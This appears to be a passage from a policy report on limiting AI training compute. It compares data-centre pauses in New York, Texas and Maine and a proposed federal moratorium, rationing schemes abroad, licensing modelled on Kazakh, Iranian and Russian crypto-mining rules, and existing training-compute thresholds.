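Six weeks before the order, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the votes as 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. For one year, the bill would stop state permits for data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more.

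DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the order with the bill. The bill would exempt projects on which construction had begun by its effective date, whereas the order's exemption depends only on whether the permit application was complete. The bill would also exempt renewals of existing permits and changes to them. Some of its duties would apply to smaller sites, since it defines a data centre as any site of 1 MW or more and its renewable energy and labour obligations begin at 5 MW. It would require the state to create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres.

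In May, Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium", two months before she announced one, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill. Hochul campaigned on the pause and won re-election in November. As of 23 November, she had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She has until the end of the year to decide.

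### Two pauses in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, to be completed "before any data center project moves forward" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The same day, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on, and suspended its first joint study of large new users. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, uses the same threshold for duties to disclose information and to reduce consumption when the grid is short of power (Troutman Pepper Locke).

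On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no air pollution or stormwater permits to data centre projects until the audit was complete.

La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a republished Texas Tribune story, reports that two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found construction permits that had been approved after the order to pause them. The commission suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review. An authority planning a pause should therefore check which permits its software grants automatically.

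The same groups also said that, within days of the September order, the commission had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Abbott's press secretary replied that the commission had approved no permits. If a pause names only data centres, people can dispute whether it also covers the power plants next to them.

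Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the permit pause as soon as voting was over. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that on 13 November Abbott's office told the commission it could resume issuing permits. The commission was issuing them again by 16 November, although ERCOT was not due to deliver its findings until 10 December. The stated reason for lifting the pause was that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how projects would affect their neighbours.

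The grid pause seems to have continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. Most projects in the queue can't start without a connection, even if they have permits. State regulators are due to discuss the audit on 17 December. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised her own pause until legislators pass new laws.

### Maine's veto and the federal bill

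Maine almost acted before New York. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill to stop approvals for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She did not object to the pause itself, so the bill might have become law with that exemption.

The federal proposal goes much further than any of the state measures. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. It is the only one of these measures that defines an AI data centre. The definition covers buildings and equipment under common ownership or control, on one site or on sites that are adjoining or "otherwise connected", if they meet either of two tests:

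- They are used to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- They have a capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and their design either delivers at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cools the hardware with liquid.

The use test has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't say what "at scale" means. A court might have to decide whether a university cluster with 1,000 chips qualifies. The hardware test is much clearer. Two eight-H100 servers together draw about 20 kW, so almost any rack of AI chips would meet it. But the hardware test applies regardless of what the site is for, so it would include a government climate-modelling supercomputer and a large Bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in liquid. The bill has no exemptions for research or medicine.

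From the day of enactment, nobody could begin or continue "the construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centres. Work on half-finished sites would have to stop. The bill does not define upgrading either, but replacing H100s with Rubins would very likely count. The state measures don't cover such a replacement unless it needs a new permit. Operators of existing sites could still run the chips they have.

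The pause has no end date. It would continue until Congress had passed one or more laws that do the following, and that expressly end it:

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity";
- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it generates with the public;
- ensure that new or upgraded AI data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and give the affected communities the power to reject them.

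*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill's aim as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". But the permanent safeguard would be a review of products before release. Once the pause ended, a developer could train a very large model for internal use only, and the bill's conditions would not limit the size of the run.

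The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for use in AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Because the conditions include union jobs and a ban on subsidies, few countries, if any, would qualify at first. The sponsors included the export ban to address the concern that developers would build elsewhere.

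To enforce the bill, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine for building during the pause. It requires quarterly public reports on every AI data centre, covering water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and several other subjects, but not the number of chips or the computing done on them. Someone drafting a training limit would want to add both.

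On the day Sanders introduced the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS News, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). In June, the bill had nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

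| Measure | Trigger | What stops | When it ends | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | Can consume 50 MW | Discretionary state environmental permits | When the impact study is final | In force |
| New York, legislature's bill | Peak demand of 20 MW | State permits | After one year | Awaiting the governor |
| Maine bill | 20 MW | Approvals for new sites | November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
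| Texas, grid pause | 75 MW | Approval to switch on | After the audit | Apparently in force |
| Texas, permit pause | Any data centre project | State environmental permits | After the audit | Ended by 16 November |
| Federal bill | AI "at scale", or over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Construction and upgrading | When Congress passes the required laws | Not enacted |

More states may follow. In October the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 15 states besides New York that were considering a ban or a pause. In New Mexico, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), the sponsors of a pause were told by colleagues in July that it was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day, and legislators were discussing a length of 18 months.

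### Training runs below the thresholds

The table shows the largest 90-day training run that would fit on a new site just below each threshold, using the conversion from the background section. The results again assume 40% utilisation and, for Rubin, NVIDIA's own power figure. The 70 MW row is the Dutch limit described below.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
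| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 MW | New York bill, Maine bill, federal hardware test | 4.4 x 10^25 | 1.0 x 10^26 | 4.4 x 10^26 |
| 50 MW | Executive Order 62 | 1.1 x 10^26 | 2.5 x 10^26 | 1.1 x 10^27 |
| 70 MW | Netherlands | 1.6 x 10^26 | 3.5 x 10^26 | 1.5 x 10^27 |
| 75 MW | Texas grid pause | 1.7 x 10^26 | 3.7 x 10^26 | 1.6 x 10^27 |

All of these runs exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even with H100s, a site that New York's order does not cover can exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. A developer willing to train for a year could perform about four times as much computation as the table indicates. To keep a 90-day run on 8-bit Rubins below 10^26 FLOP, the power threshold would have to be 4.6 MW, and a pause at that level would affect many data centres unrelated to AI.

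If Poleg is right that the largest training run up to August 2026 drew somewhat over 100 MW, no single new site below any of these thresholds could host a run of the same size with the same chips in the same time. However, a developer could link three 40 MW sites in different towns. New York combines sites only if they adjoin. The federal phrase "otherwise connected" might include sites linked by optical fibre, though the sponsors may have meant only neighbouring plots.

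The legislators chose these thresholds to address effects on grids, water and neighbours, and 50 MW is a sensible starting point if the concern is the load on a substation. A drafter who wants to limit training would do better to keep the procedure but define the threshold by computing speed, as in the sample definition given earlier.

### Why existing clusters keep running

An operator needs a construction permit before building and an approval before switching the site on. Once the operator has both, the authority has nothing left to withhold until a permit comes up for renewal or the operator wants to expand. Stopping an existing site would mean revoking the owner's existing rights. That is legally harder, and none of these measures does it.

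Sites under construction can continue during a pause if their paperwork is far enough along. Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, kept growing during both of the state's pauses. Kern reports that the owner's partner Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings were ready, which Epoch AI puts at 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle had not confirmed this. If so, Abilene added about 206 MW during the pauses. At its ratio of 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent, that is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 90-day run of 8 x 10^26 FLOP.

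The biggest existing sites could also support much larger training runs than any known so far, and their operators can replace the chips with better ones as they appear. Even if a pause stopped every site from increasing its electrical power, computing capacity at the largest site could still grow about 1.4-fold a year from better hardware alone, compared with 3.3-fold a year recently.

Withholding permits and grid connections would slow the growth of training compute, but only after a delay. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a pause in approvals that begins today mainly removes capacity that would have opened around 2028. If the pause lasts only a year and developers use the time to prepare their applications, much of the effect may disappear. A pause also makes existing sites more valuable, which favours the companies that already have the biggest clusters over newcomers.

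A pause on grid connections would also not cover off-grid sites. Kern describes a plant that Chevron is building to supply a Microsoft data centre in Texas without using the public grid. A grid operator would have no connection to refuse, although the plant will still need an air permit.

### Rationing instead of pausing

A pause treats all large applicants alike and then ends. Some governments have instead made scarcity permanent and choose among applicants.

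British Columbia allocates electricity to data centres according to what they compute. In October 2025 the province announced that its public utility, BC Hydro, would offer 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres every two years, and that companies would have to compete for it. Traditional industries such as mines and sawmills do not have to compete. The province also decided to permanently ban new grid connections for cryptocurrency mining, after several years of temporary suspensions.

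The province's 300 MW allocation for AI is the closest existing model for rationing AI computing, but it has two limitations as a way to restrict training. The AI category includes both training and inference, so a company could win power for a chatbot service and later train on the same chips. The allocation also limits total power but not the size of any one cluster. Using H100s for 90 days, one company with all 300 MW could perform 6.7 x 10^26 FLOP, while ten companies with 30 MW each could perform only 6.7 x 10^25 FLOP apiece. To restrain the largest runs, the province would also need to cap each company's award and prohibit pooling.

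Singapore adopted a similar system after it stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using a large share of the small country's power and land. It began accepting applications again in 2022 through a competition, and in July 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. Split equally, that would be 20 MW each, enough for a training run of 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP with H100s. The government announced at least 300 MW more in 2024 and opened a second competition, for at least 200 MW, at the end of 2025. Applicants had to meet strict efficiency standards and show what they would contribute to the economy. These criteria favour modern AI clusters, so the system limits training only through the small amount of capacity it awards.

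Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each data centre's application by whether the area was short of capacity, whether the applicant would bring its own generation and whether it could cut its demand on request. In practice this stopped almost all new connections around Dublin. Under the regulator's December 2025 policy, new data centres can connect again if they provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby. After a transition period, they must also cover 80% of their annual consumption with additional Irish renewable power.

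Ireland first refused grid connections to large data centres, but now allows them if developers pay for their own generation. At the $35,000 per chip used earlier, a megawatt of H100s costs about $25 million. Assuming a power plant costs $2 million per megawatt, the generation requirement adds 8% to that cost. The policy protects the grid, but a developer with enough money can still build as large a cluster as it can power.

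The Netherlands restricts large data centres through planning law. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres for a year in 2019. In 2022, a huge project by Meta in the town of Zeewolde led the national government to intervene. Municipalities may no longer allow hyperscale data centres, except in two designated areas in the north of the country. A site counts as hyperscale if it covers more than 10 hectares and has a connection of at least 70 MW.

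Requiring both conditions made sense for the sprawling campuses of the time, but it doesn't suit AI data centres well. A 100 MW site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which fill about 560 racks. At five square metres per rack, they need some 2,800 square metres, or 3% of the 10-hectare limit. Even with cooling equipment and a substation, a developer could probably keep such a site under that limit. The Dutch could close this gap by dropping the area condition.

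### The case for pauses and the case against

Supporters mostly point to local effects. WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026) reports that campaigners at the event said data centres were raising electricity bills when power was already scarce. State Senator Rachel May added that the industry was building a technology "that we cannot control". In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the New York bill, complains that technology companies have been writing their own rules. The state has much less power to impose conditions on a site once it is running, so it makes sense to write the rules first.

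In August a Siena University poll found that New York voters favoured Hochul's pause by two to one. Support may be shallow, though, since only 2% of likely voters in a Quinnipiac poll named AI data centres as the most important issue in their choice for governor.

Hochul's opponent, Bruce Blakeman, called the pause hostile to business and said it could stifle innovation and cost New Yorkers money. He also asked why the state needed a pause to work out rules it could have written over the previous four years. The cost depends on what follows the pause. Hochul has suggested that developers pay $1 million per megawatt to the communities where they build. That is about 4% of the price of the chips, so it would be unlikely to drive away a serious developer and would hardly limit training.

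A second objection is that pauses do not distinguish between training and inference. If inference makes up most AI computing, as the estimates reported by Brookings suggest, a pause on new sites mostly delays services that people use and affects training much less. Supporters of a training limit can reply that the same chips can do both, so any new inference site could also be used for training. This is true, but it is a better argument for a rule on what large clusters may do than for stopping all of them.

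Some of the sharpest criticism of pauses comes from people who want stronger measures. Hinojosa called Abbott's pause a "scam" because he could lift it whenever he liked, and the permit pause ended ten days after the election. In New Mexico, Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the first to propose a pause, worries that former supporters of a giant data centre project now back a pause to weaken the rules that follow. A statute is harder to lift than a governor's order, but it takes longer to enact. Hochul's order took effect at once, while the legislature's bill was still unsigned almost six months after the vote.

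Industry analysts doubt that the queues are a good guide to how many data centres a pause would prevent. Texas had requests for 474 GW, five times its grid's record demand, and the chairman of its utility commission expects much of that demand never to materialise. Developers often file the same project in several places. When ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW from its first study and put only 204 projects, totalling 66 GW, in its top tier. Counting all 474 GW as computing stopped by a pause would greatly overstate its effect.

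Sorting projects also gives the state information, a benefit that critics tend to overlook. Texas had struggled to get data centres to report their water use. Once grid connections depended on answering a survey of more than 250 questions, 95% of the projects in the audit did so, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott's instructions covered power, cooling, subsidies and who ultimately controls each project. Questions about the number and type of chips, and about who would use them, would have given the state a fairly complete picture of future AI clusters. But most of the answers may stay private. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish, and by 3 December only six projects had indicated that they were open to it.

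## Licensing the operators of energy-intensive computing

A licence, unlike a construction permit, stays in force after a data centre opens. It names a responsible firm and sets conditions that the authority can enforce for as long as the firm operates. If the firm breaks a condition, the authority can suspend the licence for a few months without closing the site permanently. A ban doesn't give the authority these controls, because anyone still operating under one has reason to hide.

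Kazakhstan, Iran and Russia all license or register cryptocurrency miners. Their rules are useful models of procedure but weaker evidence about limiting computing, because that was not their main aim. Kazakhstan's law, for example, lists the development of mining among its purposes.

### Kazakhstan: separate licences for sites and machines

Kazakhstan licenses cryptocurrency miners under its law on digital assets, in force since April 2023 (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2023). A firm that owns or lawfully holds a mining data centre needs a sub-type I licence, while one that keeps its own machines in somebody else's centre needs sub-type II. Both licences last three years. YB Case's *How to Obtain a Digital Mining License in Kazakhstan*, a consultancy's guide, lists fees of 8.65 million tenge for the class with stricter requirements and 21,625 tenge for the other, or about $17,000 and $43 at an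 assumed 500 tenge to the dollar.

The responsible ministry can suspend a licence for one to six months if the miner gave false information, broke the rules, failed to correct a violation after an inspection or did not report a change. Only a court can revoke a licence. The ministry also keeps a register of machines. Miners must work through an accredited pool, a service that combines many miners' computing power and divides the earnings. According to Mondaq, the pool gives the tax authority each miner's name and licence number, so the state has a source other than the miner.

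A separate statute, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Electric Power Industry*, allows miners only four sources of electricity:

- surplus power from the national grid, bought at auction within a quota that the grid operator sets;
- plants outside the national grid, unless they were connected to it before 2023;
- imports, as far as the grid can carry them;
- renewable plants that have no long-term contract with the state's central buyer.

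The 2023 cut-off prevents an existing power plant from leaving the grid to supply miners. Miners must buy at least 1 MW of average daily power, and install automatic meters and equipment that can cut their load. In Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is shifting from restricting cryptocurrency mining to its developing*, Daniyar Mubarakov, head of the miners' association, says surplus power is typically available at night. Restricting miners' power sources also depends on the companies that sell the electricity. *Kazakhstan Authorities Bust $16.5M Illegal Power Scheme for Crypto Miners* reports that investigators found electricity companies supplying miners with power meant for the public and strategic enterprises.

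Mubarakov counted 195 registered miners in 2022 and 55 in 2024, and 64 licences in April 2025. In September 2026 a vice-minister reported 76 licensed miners, five pools and about 470,000 registered machines, according to Profit.kz's *Газ и уголь будут использовать для майнинга в РК* (2026). At an assumed 3 kW each, those machines would draw 1.4 GW if they all ran at once. The real load is probably lower, since Mubarakov described most of the country's equipment as outdated.

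The official estimates of illegal mining predate the licences. In January 2022 a government reply to a member of parliament (Парламент Казахстана, 2022) put legal miners' demand at about 700 MW. A minister quoted in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down 106 Crypto Mining Farms* estimated that illegal miners used more than 1 GW. These figures imply that about 60% of mining was illegal.

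Supervision has not produced consistent figures either. The vice-minister said that miners produced about 3,600 bitcoin through Kazakh pools in 2025. Valiyeva, in *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*, cites a count of 2,300 for the same year.

Kazakhstan has since loosened its rules. A law of November 2025 removed miners' duty to sell a share of their coins on licensed Kazakh exchanges (zakonpravo.kz, *The procedure for the enactment of this Law*). Zakon.kz's *Сколько биткоинов добыли в Казахстане за год* (2026) reports that the state also lifted a ban on miners doing other business and began allowing them to use containers. Unlicensed mining is still a crime. Zakon.kz's *Казахстанец заработал 185 млн тенге на майнерах из России и лишился свободы* (2026) describes a case in which a court imposed a year in prison and confiscated all the mining equipment.

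The Government of Kazakhstan's *Правила осуществления стратегического цифрового майнинга* (2026) added a regime for very large miners in July 2026. The applicant must own a mining data centre of at least 150 MW. It can then buy electricity for ten years at no more than the power plant's regulated maximum price, from a total quota of 300 MW. In return, it gives the state 10% of its coins, after deducting electricity costs. A 90 MW project began on 12 September. A presidential decree from the same summer steers other mining towards off-grid power, according to the National Bank of Kazakhstan (2026).

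### Iran: expensive licences and cheap illegal power

Iran legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2019 and planned to charge miners a tariff based on the price of its electricity exports (The Block's *Iran decides power tariffs for crypto miners; cabinet approval pending* (2019)). The industry ministry had issued more than 1,000 licences by January 2020, according to an industry official cited in The Block's *Over 1,000 crypto miners given licenses in Iran* (2020). CoinGeek reports that a later decree gave miners a month to register their identity and the number and type of their machines, and that the ministry was to publish a list of approved sites.

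Few of the licences led to operating sites. In May 2021 the state grid company counted only 50 licensed centres, which together used 209 MW, while about 85% of mining was unlicensed (Fortune (2021)). If the 85% is a share of electricity use, unlicensed miners used almost 1,200 MW.

That month the grid company announced a four-month ban on mining. It lifted the ban in mid-September, after licensed sites shut down to relieve the grid, according to *Iran Starts Licensing Crypto Miners Under New Regulatory Framework*. The government also stopped licensed miners from operating during a cold winter. It later issued licences under a new framework and made renewable power easier for miners to obtain.

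The tariff and the shutdowns both penalised the miners who had come forward. Illegal miners connect through homes, farms or factories and pay heavily subsidised prices, or bypass the meter, according to JCFA, an Israeli think tank. It adds that the grid company has at times blamed them for 15 to 20% of the country's electricity deficit. This is an official estimate from a company that cannot meet demand and so has an interest in blaming others.

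### Russia: a register with a household exemption

Russia's cryptocurrency mining law took effect on 1 November 2024. It created registers, which are lighter than licences because applicants don't need approval for a particular project. РИА Новости's *ФНС назвала сумму налогов, которую заплатят майнеры криптовалют за 2025 год* (2026) explains that companies and sole traders must register with the tax service, while private individuals may mine without registering if they stay within an electricity limit. All miners must report the coins they mine. The limit is 6,000 kWh a month, and the tax service counted 4,000 individuals using the exemption in February 2026 (Ведомости's *ФНС сообщила о легализации свыше 5500 майнеров* (2026)).

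Firms that host other people's mining machines are listed in a separate register from miners. In May 2026 the government decided to add the internet addresses used for mining to both registers, according to ПРАЙМ's *Реестры майнеров и операторов майнинговой инфраструктуры дополнят* (2026). The registers are closed to the public, but courts, state bodies, the central bank and grid companies can request the data.

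The miners' register had 1,473 members on 1 October 2026. CNews's *Майнинг охладился* (2026) reports a consultancy's finding that 365 members had joined since January and 375 had left, the first net decline. Most had left by choice. The consultancy blames high costs, disappointing returns and the energy ministry's proposal to raise miners' electricity prices two- to fivefold.

SIA's *Конец «серой» зоны* (2026), summarising a newspaper report, compares the roughly 1,500 registered miners with an estimated 300,000 in the country. That would leave 99.5% unregistered, but the estimate counts people rather than electricity and presumably includes many who are legally exempt. Tax receipts are a better sign that large miners are not registering. The tax service expected 567 million roubles for 2025, compared with about 6 billion in the original plan. It named low registration, the low price of bitcoin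 and higher electricity prices as causes of the shortfall.

Russia bans all cryptocurrency mining, even by registered operators, in areas where power is scarce. SIA lists bans in the North Caucasus, the occupied regions of Ukraine and parts of Siberia, and says they have cut the load on the Siberian grid by 320 MW. Illegal miners risk fines of up to 10 million roubles and the loss of their machines. The register isn't public, so outsiders can't add up how much power registered miners use.

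### The choices a drafter has to make

| | Kazakhstan | Iran | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a licence or registration | Site owner, and owner of machines hosted elsewhere | Miner, who declares its machines | Miner, and host in a separate register |
| Main charge | Levy per kWh and tax on output | Electricity tariff tied to export prices | Tax on income or profit |
| Small users | No exemption | Must register | Exempt up to 6,000 kWh a month |
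| Power shortages | Quota and automatic load cuts | Seasonal shutdowns | Regional bans |

A charge on electricity would have as little effect on AI as the Chinese surcharges. Kazakhstan's levy is 2 tenge per kWh for grid electricity and 1 tenge for off-grid electricity, and Profit.kz's *Майнеры Казахстана попросили отменить налог* (2026) reports that miners want the government to abolish it. The grid rate, about 0.4 cents per kWh, would add $0.9 million to the cost of the 90-day, 100 MW training run described earlier, or about 0.5% of the combined cost of electricity and wear on the chips. A charge on revenue would be harder to apply, because a training run earns nothing until the developer sells the model, and a model for internal use may never have revenue of its own. A licence fee for AI is therefore better suited to paying for supervision than to limiting training.

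Exempting small users saves the authority a lot of work. Russia's limit corresponds to an average draw of 8.2 kW, enough for about six H100s, which could perform 1.8 x 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. A similar exemption for AI would be harmless if it applied to each developer's total, but if it applied to each site, a developer could stay exempt by spreading work such as reinforcement-learning attempts over many small sites.

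Shutdowns during power shortages help the grid, and licensed facilities are the easiest to switch off because the grid company knows where they are. A four-month shutdown would limit training only modestly, by delaying a large run and removing a third of the cluster's computing for that year. If unlicensed clusters stayed on, the shutdown would also discourage operators from applying for licenses, as may have happened in Iran.

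### A licence for a 100 MW cluster

Suppose a company applies to run the 100 MW site from the earlier examples, whose 71,000 H100s are well above the threshold in the sample definition. The applicant should be the company that controls the chips, because it decides who uses them and keeps the records. It would name its owners and describe the site, the power supply and any links to other clusters. Strategic miners in Kazakhstan already report the number, model and speed of their machines on a form, and an AI authority could use almost the same questions.

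The licence could require the operator to:

- keep the records of which jobs ran on which chips, and for whom;
- obtain permission before adding or replacing chips in a way that raises the licensed speed;
- report any customer whose training exceeds 10^25 FLOP in total;
- host no training run above a stated size unless the authority has approved that run;
- pay for a yearly independent audit of its chips, electricity and job records.

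The audit needs a small margin of error. Kazakhstan reduces a strategic miner's quota if the miner, for reasons within its control, consumes at least 5% more or less than the approved amount. Over 90 days, 5% of a 100 MW cluster's computing is 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP, so an auditor who ignored differences of that size could miss a training run above the EU's threshold.

A three-year term, as in Kazakhstan, would suit AI only if the licence specified the cluster's computing speed as well as its electrical power. If chips keep becoming more efficient at recent rates, new chips could do about 2.4 to 2.7 times as much computing with the same 100 MW by the time of renewal. At renewal, the authority would check the operator's record and could tighten the conditions for the next term. The operator of a billion-dollar cluster will want to know in advance which conditions can change.

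The Kazakh grounds for suspension (false information, uncorrected violations and unreported changes) would suit an AI licence well, with the addition of unapproved training runs and refusing access to inspectors. An idle cluster with chips that cost $2.5 billion and last four years loses about $1.7 million in value a day, so a one-month suspension would cost the operator about $50 million, plus lost revenue. The authority could also suspend only training and let the operator keep answering users' questions. This would spare customers, but inspectors would have to check the job records to confirm that the chips still running were not being used for training.

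An order suspending a cluster does not necessarily stop the training run, because a developer that has saved the parameters can copy them to another cluster and continue there. The order would also have to bind the developer and, ideally, forbid other licensed operators from resuming the run.

### When a cloud company owns the chips

Many AI developers rent their computing, so the owner and the user of a cluster can be different firms. Kazakhstan's two licence classes address a similar split, between the owner of the building and the owner of the machines. *Crypto Miners in Kazakhstan to Buy Only Surplus Power* explains that miners who rent space do not claim an electricity quota. But both classes cover firms that own or hold something physical, so an AI developer that owns neither the building nor the chips would not need a licence under either.

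Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose using cloud companies as intermediaries, much as governments require airlines to check passengers and banks to check customers. The companies would protect the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, refuse service to unlicensed developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that billing records and basic technical data would probably let cloud companies recognise large training runs and measure their compute without reading the customer's code or data. Without that access, the companies cannot currently determine finer details, such as what data a customer trained on. Customers may also try to disguise their work, which the paper treats as an unsolved problem.

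A drafter could therefore require two licences, one for the cloud company to run the facility and one for the developer to train models above a stated size. A developer with its own cluster would need both, consistent with Heim and colleagues' position that a firm should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal.

The developer's licence number also lets the authority track computing capacity rented from several providers. Suppose a developer rents 40 MW of H100s from each of three cloud companies. Each cluster is below the sample threshold, but together they far exceed it. No provider can see the total, but the authority can add up the reports if every provider records the same licence number, as Kazakh pools do for miners. This works only if providers report customers whose rentals are well below the licensing threshold.

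The two licences also let the authority penalise only the firm at fault. If a developer lies about a run, the authority can suspend its licence while the provider's other customers carry on. If the provider keeps false records, the authority can stop it from accepting new training work. With only a facility licence, the authority might have to shut down a whole cluster for one customer's breach, which it would probably hesitate to do.

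### Does licensing favour incumbents?

Critics can object that established companies can afford lawyers and auditors and can wait out delays, while newcomers can't. Under Kazakhstan's strategic regime, for example, only a few large companies are likely to qualify, according to Orda.kz's *Electricity in Exchange for Crypto*. Two sites of the minimum size would use up the 300 MW quota if they ran entirely on it. The rules also exclude applicants who have pledged their property as security, so a similar rule for AI would shut out any firm that had borrowed against its chips.

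The fall from 195 registered Kazakh miners to 55 also looks bad for licensing, but Kazakhstan was restricting their electricity at the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate. In Russia, the number of sole traders on the register decreased by 50 in the first nine months of 2026, while the number of companies rose by 40. The consultancy attributes this partly to the fact that a sole trader can close within days, whereas liquidating a company takes about four months.

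The usual reply is that a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and colleagues expect limited effects on competition because their scheme covers only the largest providers and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The sample threshold corresponds to about $1 billion of H100s. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.5% of the hardware price, which would hardly keep out a firm that could afford the cluster.

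This reply works for firms that intend to stay small, but a start-up that wants to compete with the leading developers will eventually have to cross the threshold, and a six-month wait for a licence could hurt it more than the fee. Setting a deadline for the authority's decision would help. Kazakhstan's strategic regime allows ten working days from application to decision, though an AI authority would probably need longer to examine a cluster's security. The threshold will also reach smaller firms over time unless the authority raises it.

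The number of licences the state issues matters more than the paperwork. If every qualified applicant gets one, existing operators gain little beyond a head start. If the state fixes the total amount of computing and gives existing operators first claim on it, their licences become valuable and newcomers must wait for someone to leave. A drafter who wants a fixed total could reserve part of it for new firms or auction it at each renewal, though an auction would favour the richest bidders.

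## Capping the size of a training run

A facility licence can forbid an operator from hosting training runs above a stated size. This requires choosing the size and defining what counts towards it. So far, laws that mention an amount of training compute only attach duties to it, and caps have only been proposed.

### Thresholds already in law

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
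| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; the heavier duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

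Illinois's SB 315 also uses a compute threshold. California counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 operations by training in stages.

The EU has worked out the procedure in most detail. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must estimate the model's total compute before the main run begins. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring how much compute it actually uses.

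A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safety measures to make this argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. That enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

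Much of this procedure, particularly the estimate before the run, would also suit a cap. But the Act applies to models that a provider places on the market and excludes those still in research or development, while a cap would also have to cover models that never leave the company.

### The American chip quotas of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited computing by country. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost without limit, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, each had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027.

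This unit multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as 15,824 units. The quota was therefore about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it, and companies that met security conditions could apply for larger allowances of their own.

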